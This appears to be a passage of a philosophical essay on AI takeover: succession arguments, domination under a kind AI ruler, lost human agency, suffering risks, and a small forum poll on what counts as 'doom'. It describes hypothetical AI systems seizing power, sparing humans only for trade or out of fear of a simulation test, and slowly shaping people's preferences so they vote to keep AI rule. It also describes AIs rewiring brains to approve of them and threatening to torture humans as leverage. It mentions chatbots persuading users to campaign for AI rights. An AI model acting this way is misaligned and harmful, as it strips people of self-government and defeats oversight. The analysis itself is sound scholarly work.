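Kulveit's moral objections are stronger. He thinks successionists often defend the modest claim that some succession might one day be desirable, then treat it as support for the succession likely to happen if nobody prevents it. He argues that people could still become much wiser, and that a wiser humanity might make the choice better. Most people want their own children to inherit the future, so succession would probably come about through force or trickery. He also distinguishes progress in persuasion from progress in moral philosophy.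 Some versions of ChatGPT have already persuaded users to campaign for AI rights, which supports Christiano's worry about misplaced sympathy.

Many critics don't think they need to prove that humans are better than AI systems. Vox argues that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. Williams thought that if a human agreed and offered to help them, the natural response would be to ask which side that person was on.

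Loyalty of this kind has limits. Parents may feed their own child before a stranger's, but not starve the stranger's child to give their own a second house. Similarly, partiality to humans seems a good reason to resist being killed or ruled, but a much weaker reason to claim every galaxy or to mistreat conscious AI systems that have done nothing wrong.

### If the AI systems were not conscious

Most of the case for an AI civilisation is much weaker if none of its members have experiences. Shiller explicitly assumes that they would be conscious, and what Faggella calls the flame would go out if they were not. For utilitarians who care only about pleasure and suffering, the AI systems' own lives would then add no value.

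Barnett has a partial reply, because some utilitarians count satisfied preferences as good whether or not anyone feels the satisfaction. This view is hard to accept in simple cases. A chess program reaches its goal every time it wins, but few people think each win makes the world better. However, Andreas Mogensen argues, in an interview published with a summary by Qureshi and Wiblin, that consciousness may be neither necessary nor sufficient for moral consideration. A sophisticated agent with plans and attachments might matter morally in a way that a chess program doesn't.

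An unconscious AI could also make the universe better by creating conscious beings who lived well. The value would then come from what the AI wanted, as Christiano's distinction suggests. A conscious AI, on the other hand, could fill the galaxies with lifeless machinery. Whether the ruling AI is conscious therefore tells us less about how good the future would be than whether it wants there to be good lives.

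Barnett considers the objection that unaligned AI systems might be only 70 per cent likely to be conscious while humans certainly are. He replies that AI systems might also be more conscious than humans, which could make up the difference in expected value. But people could lose a great deal by handing over control before they knew. Suppose a human future is worth 1, and an AI civilisation is equally likely to be worth 2 or nothing, depending on whether its members are conscious. Both futures then have an expected value of 1. If humans kept control until they learned the answer and then chose the better future, they could expect

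0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

A takeover would remove the extra half, even though an AI civilisation looked as good as a human one beforehand. Barnett rejects this kind of argument because it assumes that later generations of humans would have the right values and act on the answer. He has a point, given how people treat animals they believe can suffer. If humans would ignore the answer, waiting gains nothing. But even a one-in-five chance that they would act on it is worth 0.1 in the example. Humans could also still hand over power later, whereas they might never be able to take it back.

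### What sparing humans would reveal

If an AI took power and kept everyone alive, that may be evidence that it had good values and that its civilisation would be a good one. The evidence is weaker the more often an AI with bad values would also spare people. Such an AI might do so for the sake of trade, as Greenblatt suggests, or because it suspected that someone was testing it in a simulation, like the civilisations in Christiano's thought experiment.

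Suppose that 20 per cent of AI systems able to take over have good values, and that 95 per cent of those would spare humans. If 60 per cent of the others would also spare humans for reasons of trade or caution, then the chance that an AI that spares people has good values is

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.28.

Human survival raises the chance that the AI has good values only from 20 to 28 per cent. If just 10 per cent of AIs without good values would spare people, survival would raise that chance to about 70 per cent. With the original figures, killing is stronger evidence than survival, since an AI that killed everyone would have only a 3 per cent chance of having good values.

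Merely keeping humans alive is especially weak evidence about an AI's values because it takes so few resources. An AI would reveal more by helping beings who had nothing to offer and no one to bargain for them, such as wild animals or its own obsolete copies. It would reveal more still by giving up power it could safely keep. Treating humans comfortably is somewhat better evidence than keeping them in a sealed habitat, but a trading partner who wanted humans to be happy could bargain for their comfort too.

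Even weak evidence about an AI's values can matter a great deal on the impartial long-term view, where the survivors' own share of resources counts for almost nothing. Suppose an AI civilisation with good values is worth half as much as a human one, and any other AI civilisation is worth 2 per cent as much. By the figures above, the AI civilisation would on average be worth about 0.16 times as much as a human one after a takeover that spared people, and about 0.03 times as much after one that killed everyone, so learning that people had survived would raise the expected value of what the AI did with the rest of the universe.

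Keeping people alive wouldn't necessarily make the AI civilisation better. If humans persuaded an AI with bad values to spare them by offering it something in return, they would save billions of lives, but the AI would still do the same things with the other galaxies.

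## What people lose when they live well but no longer govern themselves

Suppose AI systems take power and treat people kindly. They cure most diseases, end poverty and leave people free to raise families and follow football. People are healthier and happier than when humans ran the world. Many would still feel that something had gone wrong, and philosophers disagree about what it is and how much it matters.

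### Three kinds of disempowerment

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three losses that people often confuse. He starts with two meanings of power. Power over someone is the ability to get them to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. Power to act is the ability to do a wide range of things, such as those that make up a good life.

Domination is illegitimate power over someone. A basketball coach has power over the players because he decides how they train and who plays where, but Bales thinks he doesn't dominate them if he has the team's consent and works for its good. An AI that could direct people's work however it liked, whatever they thought, would dominate them.

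Incapacitation is the loss of the power to build a good life, including the power to find food and shelter, form friendships and do something meaningful. AI systems could incapacitate people without giving them orders, for example by taking the land and energy that people live on.

Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales imagines AI systems building a civilisation across the Milky Way while humans keep most of the Earth's resources. People would run their own planet but have almost no say in anything else.

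Someone can become more capable without making anyone else worse off, whereas domination always means that someone else loses. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and influential while giving patients more years to pursue their own plans. AI systems could likewise become enormously capable and leave every human better able to live as they wish. People could then gain power over their daily lives while losing any say over the future.

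| Situation | Can people build good lives? | Does an AI have power over them? | Do humans shape civilisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind AI systems supervise everyone | Yes, better than today | Yes | No |
| Humans hold the Earth with weapons that deter attack, and AI systems have the rest of the galaxy | Yes | Little | Only on Earth |
| An AI with modest aims forces people to work for it | Perhaps not | Yes | Largely |
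| AI systems take the resources people need and otherwise ignore them | No | Not directly | No |

Bales leaves open how bad each loss would be, and whether some might be desirable. A cruel dictator losing control of a country differs from a democracy losing control of itself. In the galaxy example, he thinks it matters whether the AI systems build a good civilisation with what they have. People living under kind supervision have the more immediate complaint that someone else has power over them.

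### Why a kind master is still a master

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might "decide to keep us as pets". *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) argues that this would be a disaster however good the owners were. It relies on the republican theory of freedom defended by the philosopher Philip Pettit.

On a common view, often called negative liberty, people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. *Digital Domination* (2025) contrasts this with positive liberty, whose defenders worry that people may be enslaved by their own desires. Republican theorists worry about actual masters, including those who never give an order. For Pettit, one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the person interfering to consider the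 interests of the people affected, as those people see them. A horse whose rider holds the reins loosely may go where it pleases, but it isn't free, because the rider could tighten them at any time.

Pettit's theory allows for government, because citizens of a well-run democracy can challenge the laws that restrict them and remove the people who make those laws. A benevolent dictator might pass the same laws and still dominate everyone, because the citizens would have no such check.

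An AI could try to answer the charge by asking people what they want and then doing it. Sparrow thinks this reply has some merit, but he says a government must do more than listen. If it fails to convince its citizens, they must be able to stop it, ultimately by overthrowing it. Humans could not overthrow a superintelligence that could defeat any attempt to limit its power, so they would be safe only because it didn't want to hurt them.

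Sparrow expects the loss of self-government to affect daily life. Pettit's "eyeball test" is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. People under AI rule might try to please their rulers, as dogs try to please their owners, and find it hard to make plans without wondering how the AI would react. These effects depend on fear, which people might not feel after three generations of safety. A republican would say they were still unfree, like the slave of a reliably gentle master.

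The argument is a persuasive reason to prefer self-government to kind AI rule, but a much weaker reason to think kind AI rule is nearly as bad as mass death. People under domination can love, learn and enjoy themselves, and killing them wouldn't make them freer. Sparrow concludes that concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence. But he allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, and an obvious one would be if everyone would otherwise die.

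### Whether the argument applies to an AI

A drought can restrict people's choices as severely as a tyrant can, but people don't think of it as a master. If AI rule were only a set of automatic processes, people might have a complaint against whoever built the machines but not against the machines themselves. An AI that understood objections and decided whether to act on them would be much more like a human ruler. Its ability to refuse a request, which a drought lacks, seems more relevant to domination than whether it is human or conscious.

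An AI ruler whose own values reliably restrain it is a harder case. Sparrow distinguishes an AI that would never want to harm people from one that couldn't want to harm them. He thinks the first would still dominate us, because it could harm us if it wanted to. The second might leave us free, but he doubts that anyone could build such a superintelligence, and he wonders whether something with such rigid limits on its desires would be an agent. And if its fixed idea of human interests differed from what people actually wanted, nobody could correct it.

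Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that most of us can't want to torture a child for fun, yet we are still agents. He then applies Sparrow's argument to a perfectly good God. On that argument, God would dominate humans too, because they couldn't overthrow God or meet God as an equal. Anyone who accepted the argument would therefore have to hope that God doesn't exist.

Luck concludes that people shouldn't want complete freedom. He imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, sets out to attack every alien civilisation that might become a threat. An AI that couldn't act against human interests would be unable to stop the attack, so Luck prefers one that dominates humanity and could. He thinks people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much freedom as they can have alongside a power that interferes only when interfering is right. He finds some support for this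 in how parents treat children.

Luck gives good reason to think that domination is sometimes worth accepting, but it can still be a loss. In his example, the benefit goes mainly to the aliens. Bales takes a similar position on power that happens to benefit the people under it without being used for their sake. He counts it as domination, and thinks one must weigh that harm against the benefits. The comparison with parents is also limited, because children grow up and their parents' authority ends. Luck isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

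Humans under AI rule might be unable to tell whether a decision was arbitrary. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. People can contest an arbitrary decision only if they can recognise that it is arbitrary, and they might be unable to follow a superintelligence's reasons.

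People who don't understand a ruler's reasoning can still judge the ruler by results, such as whether children have stopped dying of malaria. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. But Rost points out that Raz's theory applies only where people can assess the ruler's record for themselves, which would be much harder for a plan meant to take 500 years.

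Even an excellent record might not give an AI the right to rule. David Estlund, whom Rost cites, uses the phrase "expert/boss fallacy" for the assumption that knowing better makes someone the boss. A doctor usually knows more about a patient's illness than the patient does, but still needs the patient's permission to operate.

Bales suggests that AI systems that cared about people might build institutions to restrain those that didn't, which could make humans much safer. On Pettit's theory, though, people would then depend on the goodwill of the AI systems protecting them, unless they had some control over those systems too. Rost thinks better institutions could help keep an AI within a limited area of authority, but he doesn't think they could solve the problem of domination when the gap in ability between humans and AI is permanent. He says political philosophy has no adequate theory for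 that case.

### From agents to recipients

People might also stop running their own lives even if no one has power over them. *The rise of the robots and the crisis of moral patiency* (Danaher, 2019) argues that automation turns people from moral agents, who set goals and take responsibility for pursuing them, into mere recipients of what others do for them. Everyone is both an agent and a recipient, but the balance can change, as it does when someone falls seriously ill. Danaher compares agency to a muscle that wastes away without exercise. His extreme example is the film *Wall-E*, in which robots that seem to care about their human passengers run a spaceship while the passengers lie in motorised chairs, eating and watching screens.

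Losing agency in one area may do no harm, since someone who no longer has to drive can spend the time on something better. But Danaher worries that automation is spreading through three large areas at once, so people who retreat from one find it spreading in the next too.

He begins with work, which lets people support their families and contribute to society. A basic income would replace their wages, but they would receive a benefit instead of producing something of value. They could spend their free time on politics, but algorithms are taking over government too. An official who stops someone's welfare payments because a program flags possible fraud, without understanding why, does little more than approve the program's decision. Even in private life, people already let software find their partners and manage their exercise.

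This loss differs from Bales's three because people could keep every capacity they needed for a good life and not use it. It is also less certain than domination. People still play chess, though computers have beaten the best players for decades. Under light supervision, people could still run a choir, a farm or a town council if they were willing to do difficult things they no longer had to do. A kind AI could encourage them by sometimes refusing to help, as a good teacher does. But the AI would then be deciding how much agency people had, which republicans would also object to.

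Danaher's passengers may be happy, so his argument matters only if happiness isn't all that matters. The standard test of that idea is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The machine can give people any experience they like, so a person floating in a tank would believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and be a certain sort of person, not just feel as if they do.

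People may refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine partly because they are attached to the life they already have. When Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked people to imagine they had been in such a machine all along, about half preferred to stay, and more did when told their real life was terrible. That weakens Nozick's evidence, but it also means many people would give up a familiar and pleasant life to live in the real world.

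Life under kind AI rule would have most of what Nozick's experience machine lacks. People's friends and children would be real, and if they wrote novels, they would really have written them. Nozick also described a "result machine", which produces in the world whatever result a person would have produced herself. This is closer to life under a capable and generous AI. He found it disturbing that such machines would live our lives for us.

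How much people lose when an AI does something in their place depends on the activity. A woman who had planned to spend her career fighting malaria should be delighted if an AI eradicated the disease first. Writing a novel or bringing up a child is different, because much of the value lies in doing it oneself.

People want good laws, whoever writes them, but many also want to take part in deciding how they live together. In the slow-loss scenario, where elections continue but no longer decide anything, voters would be in something like an experience machine, because they would feel as if they governed themselves when they did not.

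### The objection that most people are powerless already

One objection is that most people have little power to lose. A nurse in Leeds has almost no influence over interest rates, wars or the design of AI systems. If kind AI systems replaced the politicians and executives who now make the large decisions, the nurse's day might hardly change, except that the hospital would run better. Billions of people live under governments they can't vote out. Most of them don't think their lives are ruined, and many would say that their family, health and work matter far more to them than their influence over civilisation. Some people extend the objection to humanity as a whole, arguing that nobody can lose control of the course of history because nobody ever had it.

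The objection is right that a life without political influence can be a very good one. Anyone who claims that losing this influence is as bad for a person as dying has to explain why so few powerless people seem to agree. But the objection is much weaker as an argument that nothing important would be lost.

The most direct reply is that people have power together that none of them has alone. Suppose that a voter has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and that the better result is worth £500 to each of 60 million people. Her vote then has an expected value to the country of

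60 million × £500 ÷ 10 million = £3,000.

One voter's influence is tiny, but it isn't worthless, and voters together decide who governs. Switzerland didn't let women vote in national elections until 1971. A single vote would have made almost no difference to any one woman's life, and many Swiss women lived comfortably without one. Even so, most people now think the country wronged them.

The Swiss comparison is imperfect because excluding women also marked them as inferior to their own husbands and brothers, while AI rule would exclude all humans equally. Ranking below an AI is less clearly humiliating, and people might get used to it more easily than to ranking below their neighbours.

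Another reply is that people can sometimes change their rulers, even if they have little influence on what those rulers do. Suppose half of all new rulers are good and half are bad, and voters remove the bad ones after 4 years but keep the good ones for 12. Bad rulers will then govern 25 per cent of the time. If the first ruler stays for ever, there is a 50 per cent chance that bad rule never ends. Citizens don't need this protection if they know that their ruler is good and will stay good. Under AI rule, they would have to be sure of both, with no way to act if they were wrong.

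People already hand important decisions to bodies they didn't elect, such as central banks and constitutional courts. Rost notes that this works because legislatures or voters can monitor those bodies and take their powers back. A nurse can't dismiss the governor of the central bank, but she and her fellow citizens could change the law under which he holds office.

Permanence is the most important difference between AI rule and ordinary powerlessness. Medieval serfs had little say in how they were governed, but many of their descendants can vote. People living under a dictatorship can hope that their children will outlive it. Permanent AI rule would remove that hope for everyone. How much this matters depends on how long people live and how much later generations count. For someone who cares only about people alive now, and expects them to live another forty years, permanent powerlessness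 is not much worse than forty years of it. It is far worse if those people could live for centuries, or if their descendants' claims count too.

### A future without a ceiling

A future fails Nesov's no-ceiling standard for a good future, from *Levels of Doom*, if AI systems stop people from speeding up their minds, keeping backup copies of themselves, or avoiding death by old age. But the standard allows growing into a more powerful being and reaching a sensible result to be as hard as becoming the best in the world at something is today.

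Whether a change is hard or forbidden matters even to people who don't want to make it. A girl from a poor village may fail to become a surgeon because the exams are too hard. But if the law bars villagers from studying medicine, everyone in the village has a grievance, including those who don't want to study it.

Nesov's standard also bears on the republican argument. If some humans could eventually match the AI systems in ability, the gap between rulers and ruled would not be permanent, and people might be able to contest what the AI systems did. But humans who had become that powerful could dominate those who stayed as they were. Nesov expects that some of them would think it good to leave ordinary people reasonable resources, and would use their influence to make sure this happened. Ordinary people would then depend on the kindness of former humans as well as AI systems, though they would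 at least have had the chance to join those former humans.

An AI might defend a limit on how powerful humans can become by arguing that extremely powerful beings are dangerous. Governments restrict access to explosives for a similar reason. That argument could justify a limit on everyone, but it is a poor defence of one that AI systems impose only on humans.

### Control as a means to other things

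Some people value control only for what it brings them. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They observe that a farmer who can't cook will stay hungry after a great harvest. People ultimately need food, shelter and company, and they might keep control of these things without directly controlling AI systems. Chin and colleagues also cite Sven Nyholm's point that self-control is usually good, but control over other people can amount to slavery. If AI systems are moral patients, humans might do wrong by insisting on controlling them.

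People ruled by a kind and perfectly reliable AI would still seem to have grounds for complaint if their goals included making decisions themselves, though a strict version of this view implies they would have none. Many colonies demanded independence without assurance that it would make them richer. Rost cites Andreas Follesdal for the idea that communities have reason to govern themselves even when a higher authority would govern more efficiently. Chin and colleagues similarly require in their definition that the goals not be foregone conclusions, so people whose every wish came true whatever they did would not be in control, even though they got what they wanted.

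Chin and colleagues also stress that people can lose control at one level and keep it at another. Someone might run her household and help govern her town while having no influence over the planet. AI rule might then take very little from someone whose main goals concern her family and her garden, while someone who had devoted his life to making humanity wiser would lose much more.

### Whether contentment counts as consent

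If people under kind AI rule said in a secret ballot that they were happy with it, that would normally be strong evidence that the arrangement was good for them. But Bales notes that one way to exercise power is to shape what people believe and want to suit yourself. If AI systems did this, humans might keep every vote they have now, but the AI systems would still control the direction of civilisation.

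An AI could shape people's preferences gently. Suppose it runs the schools and recommends the books, and over three generations stories about independence and rebellion become rarer. Nobody bans them or forcibly rewires anyone's mind. Eventually, 98 per cent of people vote to keep AI rule. If the AI could have won the same majority for almost any arrangement, the vote is very weak evidence that this one is good.

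Parents, schools, churches and advertisers all shape children's values now, but they promote different ones, and a teenager who rejects one influence can turn to another. An AI ruler without rivals could remove that variety without intending to. The AI's influence alone isn't a sufficient objection, because all preferences come from somewhere, and an AI with that much power would affect people's values whatever it did. Even a decision to leave education entirely to humans would have consequences.

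Contentment is better evidence of consent if people understand how they came to feel as they do, can hear from those who disagree, and could change something by voting differently. A kind AI could easily satisfy the first two conditions. It could satisfy the third only by being willing to give up power, in which case humans would still be able to remove their rulers.

Suppose the AI satisfied the first two, and people who had read all the old arguments for self-government still found them quaint. They might be right. People alive today also got their attachment to self-government from the societies they grew up in, so neither generation is a neutral judge. Bales similarly argues that disenfranchising humans might be just once AI systems that are moral patients outnumber them, but that this wouldn't make it desirable to people still deciding whether to create those systems. Later generations'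 contentment could be a good reason to leave their world alone, but it is a much weaker reason to create that world, because a sufficiently capable ruler could raise people to be content with almost anything.

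## When survival under AI rule would be worse than extinction

Survival under AI rule would be worse than extinction if survivors' lives contained more suffering than good, this continued for a very long time, and nobody could end it or escape. But people who no longer govern themselves can still be glad to be alive, and while they are, dying would take more from them than AI rule has.

### Lives worse than death

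Many people think some lives are worse than death. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom thought that being incontinent, depending on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed would be worse than death.

But the patients were judging these conditions in advance, and people can find more to live for in bad circumstances than outsiders expect. Researchers in the slums of Calcutta found residents less satisfied with their lives than richer people, but more satisfied than one might guess. A mother who had lost two daughters took joy in her surviving son, her marriage and her daily prayers. Poverty or confinement under AI rule would therefore be weak evidence that survivors' lives were worse than death, though constant pain or terror would be much stronger evidence.

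The duration of the misery matters because people can recover from a terrible decade, and their descendants may live well for centuries afterwards. The misery would not last for ever if people could leave, decline to have children or retake control. An AI that bred humans in captivity and repaired every injury could take away all these means of escape.

### Dystopias and astronomical suffering

Ord calls a civilisation locked into a terrible form an "unrecoverable dystopia". He thinks it would have "little or no value", which would make it about as bad as extinction, not clearly worse. His dystopias include some that nobody wants, some that a few impose on the rest, and some that most of their inhabitants want. A contented population under AI rule might belong to the third group. A permanent prison camp would belong to the second, and is much more plausibly worse than extinction.

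Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, defines risks of astronomical suffering, or "s-risks", as risks of events that "bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". The definition concerns only the amount of suffering, whatever else the future contains. In one of the paper's examples, an event adds 10^25 unhappy beings to a future that already has 10^35 happy ones. This is an s-risk because the number of victims is enormous, but many people would still prefer this future to an empty universe, since it has ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one.

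Sotala and Gloor's narrower category, the "pan-generational net suffering outcome", comes closer to "worse than extinction". In such an outcome, more of the people who ever live have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones. Counting people is only a rough guide, since it ignores how happy or unhappy they are.

Most victims in s-risk scenarios are beings other than human survivors. Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) considers an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would still need scientists, engineers and maintenance robots, some of which might be able to suffer, and it might experiment on sentient creatures. If it would do all this whether or not it spared humanity, killing everyone on Earth would not help its workers. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* likewise suggests that most expected future harm plausibly comes from worlds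 run by indifferent or malicious agents.

Suffering among AI workers could therefore make a takeover worse than an asteroid impact that killed everyone. But it would make surviving a takeover worse than dying in one only if sparing humans somehow increased that suffering. Whether surviving is worse than dying usually depends most on what the survivors' own lives are like.

### A slightly bad life for a very long time

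Even mild misery can outweigh the benefits of surviving if it lasts long enough. Suppose AI systems spare all eight billion people, who live for another forty years at four-fifths of the value of present-day life. If extinction counts as zero, their survival is worth

8 billion × 40 × 0.8 = 256 billion present-day years.

Conditions then get worse, and each year of life in later generations is worth −0.05, slightly worse than not existing. If the population stays at eight billion, each year adds misery equivalent to losing 0.4 billion years of present-day life. After 640 years, the misery has cancelled all the good that came from sparing people. After a million years, the misery is more than 1,500 times as large as that good. On a total view, extinction at the start would have been better.

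This result depends on the survivors never recovering. Bostrom's figure of a billion people at a time for a billion years comes to 10^18 years of life, while a million years of mild misery would cancel out 4 × 10^14 of those years. If life after a recovery were as good as it is today, a chance of recovery above 0.04 per cent (1 in 2,500) would make survival better on the total view.

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, gives a reason to reject such a bargain. He thinks it is especially wrong to expose people to a risk of extreme suffering, without their consent, for a benefit that goes to others and doesn't relieve anything bad. The generations who suffered would not enjoy the recovery. His objection is weaker when the misery is as mild as in the example, but it would be powerful if survivors were in agony.

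### How the verdict depends on the theory

Most theories that count welfare agree about a future in which every later generation has lives slightly worse than nothing, but they disagree about mixed futures. Suppose nine in ten people born under AI rule have good lives, worth +1 each, and one in ten has a bad life, worth −1.

| View of later generations | Every life is slightly worse than nothing | Nine in ten live well and one in ten is miserable |
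|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Worse than extinction | Better than extinction |
| Suffering counts ten times as much as happiness | Worse | Worse |
| Only miserable lives count for or against creating people | Worse | Worse |
| Human continuity matters above all | Better | Better |

For a total utilitarian, every ten people in the mixed future add 9 − 1 = 8. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the same ten add 9 − 10 = −1. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this weighting a "normative exchange rate". Survival in the mixed future is worse than extinction once the rate exceeds nine to one.

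On one suffering-focused view, no amount of happiness can make up for torture, so a single victim could outweigh a galaxy of happy people. On another, found in Buddhist and Epicurean thought, happiness is just the absence of suffering, and creating more of it has no value in itself, so it can't offset suffering.

The third row of the table reflects a common intuition called the asymmetry. Most people think a couple has no duty to have a child just because the child would be happy, but that it would be wrong to conceive a child certain to experience only pain. Knutsson similarly denies that the absence of new happy lives is a disaster, and says nothing is wrong with a lifeless planet staying lifeless.

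These views apply to more than AI rule. Some people will be miserable under any government, so the asymmetry seems to count against almost every human future, including a free and prosperous one. A supporter might accept that result, but the view would still be a poor explanation of why AI rule in particular could be worse than extinction.

These views are compatible with objecting to the killing of people who are alive now. Sotala and Gloor point out that someone can think never existing is no loss and still think it is bad to be killed against one's wishes. Knutsson says each death in an extinction could be a "personal disaster". Tomasik, whose main goal is to reduce suffering, urges people who share his aims to cooperate with those who want humanity to spread into space, in return for stronger safeguards against suffering.

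Someone who values human continuity might prefer survival no matter how miserable it was. How long that preference holds depends on whether continuity adds value once or every year. If human survival had a one-off value equal to 1,000 billion present-day years, extinction in the earlier example would become better 2,500 years later than it otherwise would. If continuity instead added more than 0.4 billion present-day years of value every year, survival would always be better. That view would be hard to defend to the people whose suffering keeps the species going. Frick wants humanity to survive only in a flourishing state, so his view gives little support to preserving it in torment.

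### Minds changed without consent

In notes on fatalities for Redwood Research, Greenblatt counts living people as dead if an AI changes them without their informed consent in a way that they would consider at least as bad as death, or that makes them extremely different people. His example is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to be highly approving of it. By this definition, humanity could count as extinct even if eight billion people were alive and happy.

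Theories of personal identity give only limited support to the idea that rewiring people to adore an AI would replace them with someone else. On a biological view, a person is a living organism, and the same organism wakes up after the rewiring. On a psychological view, people survive if enough of their memories, intentions and character carry over. Suppose a woman now adores the AI but still remembers her childhood, loves her children and speaks Portuguese. She has probably survived on this view too. Only a much more thorough change would replace her with someone else.

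Even a thorough psychological change might not feel like death to someone expecting it. If an AI told her that it would replace her memories and character tonight and torture her body tomorrow, she would probably be terrified of the torture, as if it would happen to her. Bernard Williams used cases like this in 1970 to cast doubt on psychological theories of identity.

Greenblatt doesn't count it as extinction if people knowingly choose to become very inhuman beings, and he doesn't count uploading as death if the person would be fine with it on reflection. But whether someone still exists doesn't depend on their consent. If scanning a brain and destroying the body kills the person, it kills volunteers too. Greenblatt's category is therefore mainly a moral judgement about which changes are as bad as death, although his "extremely different person" condition overlaps with psychological theories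 of identity.

The judgement is reasonable for some changes, but counting them as deaths hides important differences. Rewired parents could still bring up their children, and someone might one day reverse the rewiring. A person who cares only about feeling happy might even benefit from it. People who want to form their own convictions would suffer a severe loss, much more abrupt than if a kindly ruler shaped preferences over generations. None of this makes a rewired life worse than no life, but it would be worse if the AI also left people in pain and removed their wish to escape.

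### How likely such outcomes are

Most estimates of future suffering are about the future as a whole, not about people who survive a takeover. Tomasik thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that space colonisation by humans or their successors would cause more suffering than it prevented. He leaves out happiness, so his figure is not the probability that the future would be worse than nothing.

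Althaus and Gloor accept that expected happiness in the future exceeds expected suffering, perhaps by a good deal, if the two count equally. But they think most of the expected happiness comes from a few extremely good scenarios, so a typical future is less likely to be good. They also argue that astronomical suffering could come about in many different ways. If there were ten independent routes to it, each with a 2 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be

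1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18 per cent.

The routes are unlikely to be independent, because many require a powerful AI that doesn't care about suffering. Althaus and Gloor also admit that many of the same processes could create happiness by accident.

DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes three kinds of suffering: suffering that is a side effect of some larger goal, suffering that agents cause on purpose, and suffering from natural processes. Human survivors are probably less likely than AI workers to suffer as a side effect. An indifferent AI would have little use for humans, except perhaps as experimental subjects, and would be more likely to kill them than to keep them alive in misery.

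Greenblatt thinks deliberate cruelty is unlikely too. He finds it unclear why anyone would care about doing terrible things to one powerless group of humans, and he doubts that odd preferences about them would survive an AI's reflection. Such preferences might still lead to a universe somewhat worse than an empty one, though probably much less bad than one designed to maximise suffering. He puts the chance that an active wish to harm people causes many deaths at 8 per cent, but he doesn't estimate how often survivors would have lives worse than death.

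An AI that cared about humans in a distorted way might be more dangerous to survivors than an indifferent one, because it would have a reason to keep them alive. Sotala and Gloor worry about systems that get human values mostly right but with a serious flaw. In Victorian London, for example, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would cause improper dreams. An AI that learned its values from such a society might continue to deny women pain relief. One reader of Greenblatt's notes guessed that an AI with a garbled concern for humans would almost always simulate crude people who praised its work all day.

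Even an AI with no interest in cruelty would have a motive to harm people if powerful agents threatened one another. Suppose one AI wants territory and another cares about human welfare. The first could threaten to torture humans unless the second gave way. Greenblatt thinks such threats would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. Sotala and Gloor say that giving an AI the goal of reducing suffering could encourage its rivals to create suffering to coerce it.

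This worry complicates one of Greenblatt's main reasons for expecting people to survive, which is that someone else might compensate an AI for keeping them alive. Anyone willing to do that might also offer something to prevent human suffering, so survivors would be useful as hostages. An AI would have little reason to threaten someone known never to give in. But it might misjudge them, or carry out a threat to protect its reputation, and the survivors would suffer as a result.

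## What surveys show about how people compare the outcomes

Hardly anyone has asked people directly how survival under AI rule compares with mass death. The closest attempt is an informal poll posted in December 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, many of whom worry about AI. Only 21 people answered the poll's main question. Researchers and pollsters have asked thousands of other people about extinction or AI, but they have mostly left out AI rule or put it in the same question as extinction.

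### What people call doom

The poll was meant to find out what people mean when they give a probability of doom. Respondents saw eleven possible results of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, arranged along a line. They marked the mildest one they would still call doom.

1. A suffering catastrophe.
2. Human extinction.
3. The AI keeps about a thousand people alive in a space station for ever.
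4. The AI saves about a thousand people in a bunker while its expansion overheats the Earth, and humans eventually repopulate the planet.
5. The AI freezes people until the Earth has recovered, then revives them to live there.
6. A catastrophe kills, say, 10 per cent of people, and the AI takes control.
7. A catastrophe kills the same share, but the AI does not take control.
8. The AI takes control without bloodshed and sets up a surveillance state to prevent rival AIs and human expansion into space, while human welfare rises rapidly.
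9. The AI does the same with a light touch.
10. Some people become very rich, nobody else is worse off, and humans control expansion into space.
11. Every group becomes much better off but inequality grows, and humans control expansion into space.

About 80 per cent of respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. This is a little surprising because people who focus on the long-term future are common on this forum, and the poll's author had pointed out that many such people would call a takeover an existential catastrophe even if human welfare rose rapidly.

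Eighty per cent of the 21 respondents is about 17 people. If the 21 had been a random sample of the forum's readers, the true share could plausibly have been between 60 and 92 per cent. But the respondents chose to take part, and a few probably came from another site where the author had mentioned the poll, so their answers are poor evidence about effective altruists in general and no evidence about the public.

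The poll is better evidence that people who discuss AI risk with one another can mean different things by the same number. Twelve respondents estimated the chance of a catastrophe with mass loss of life, and their median answer was 15 per cent. Only five to seven people answered each of the other questions, which included acceptable risk and the chance of disempowerment without mass death. The median estimate for disempowerment was also 15 per cent. Someone who held both estimates would put the chance of doom at 15 per cent if "doom" meant only mass death and at 30 per cent if it also included disempowerment. The definition mattered much more for one respondent, who put disempowerment at 60 per cent and mass death far lower.

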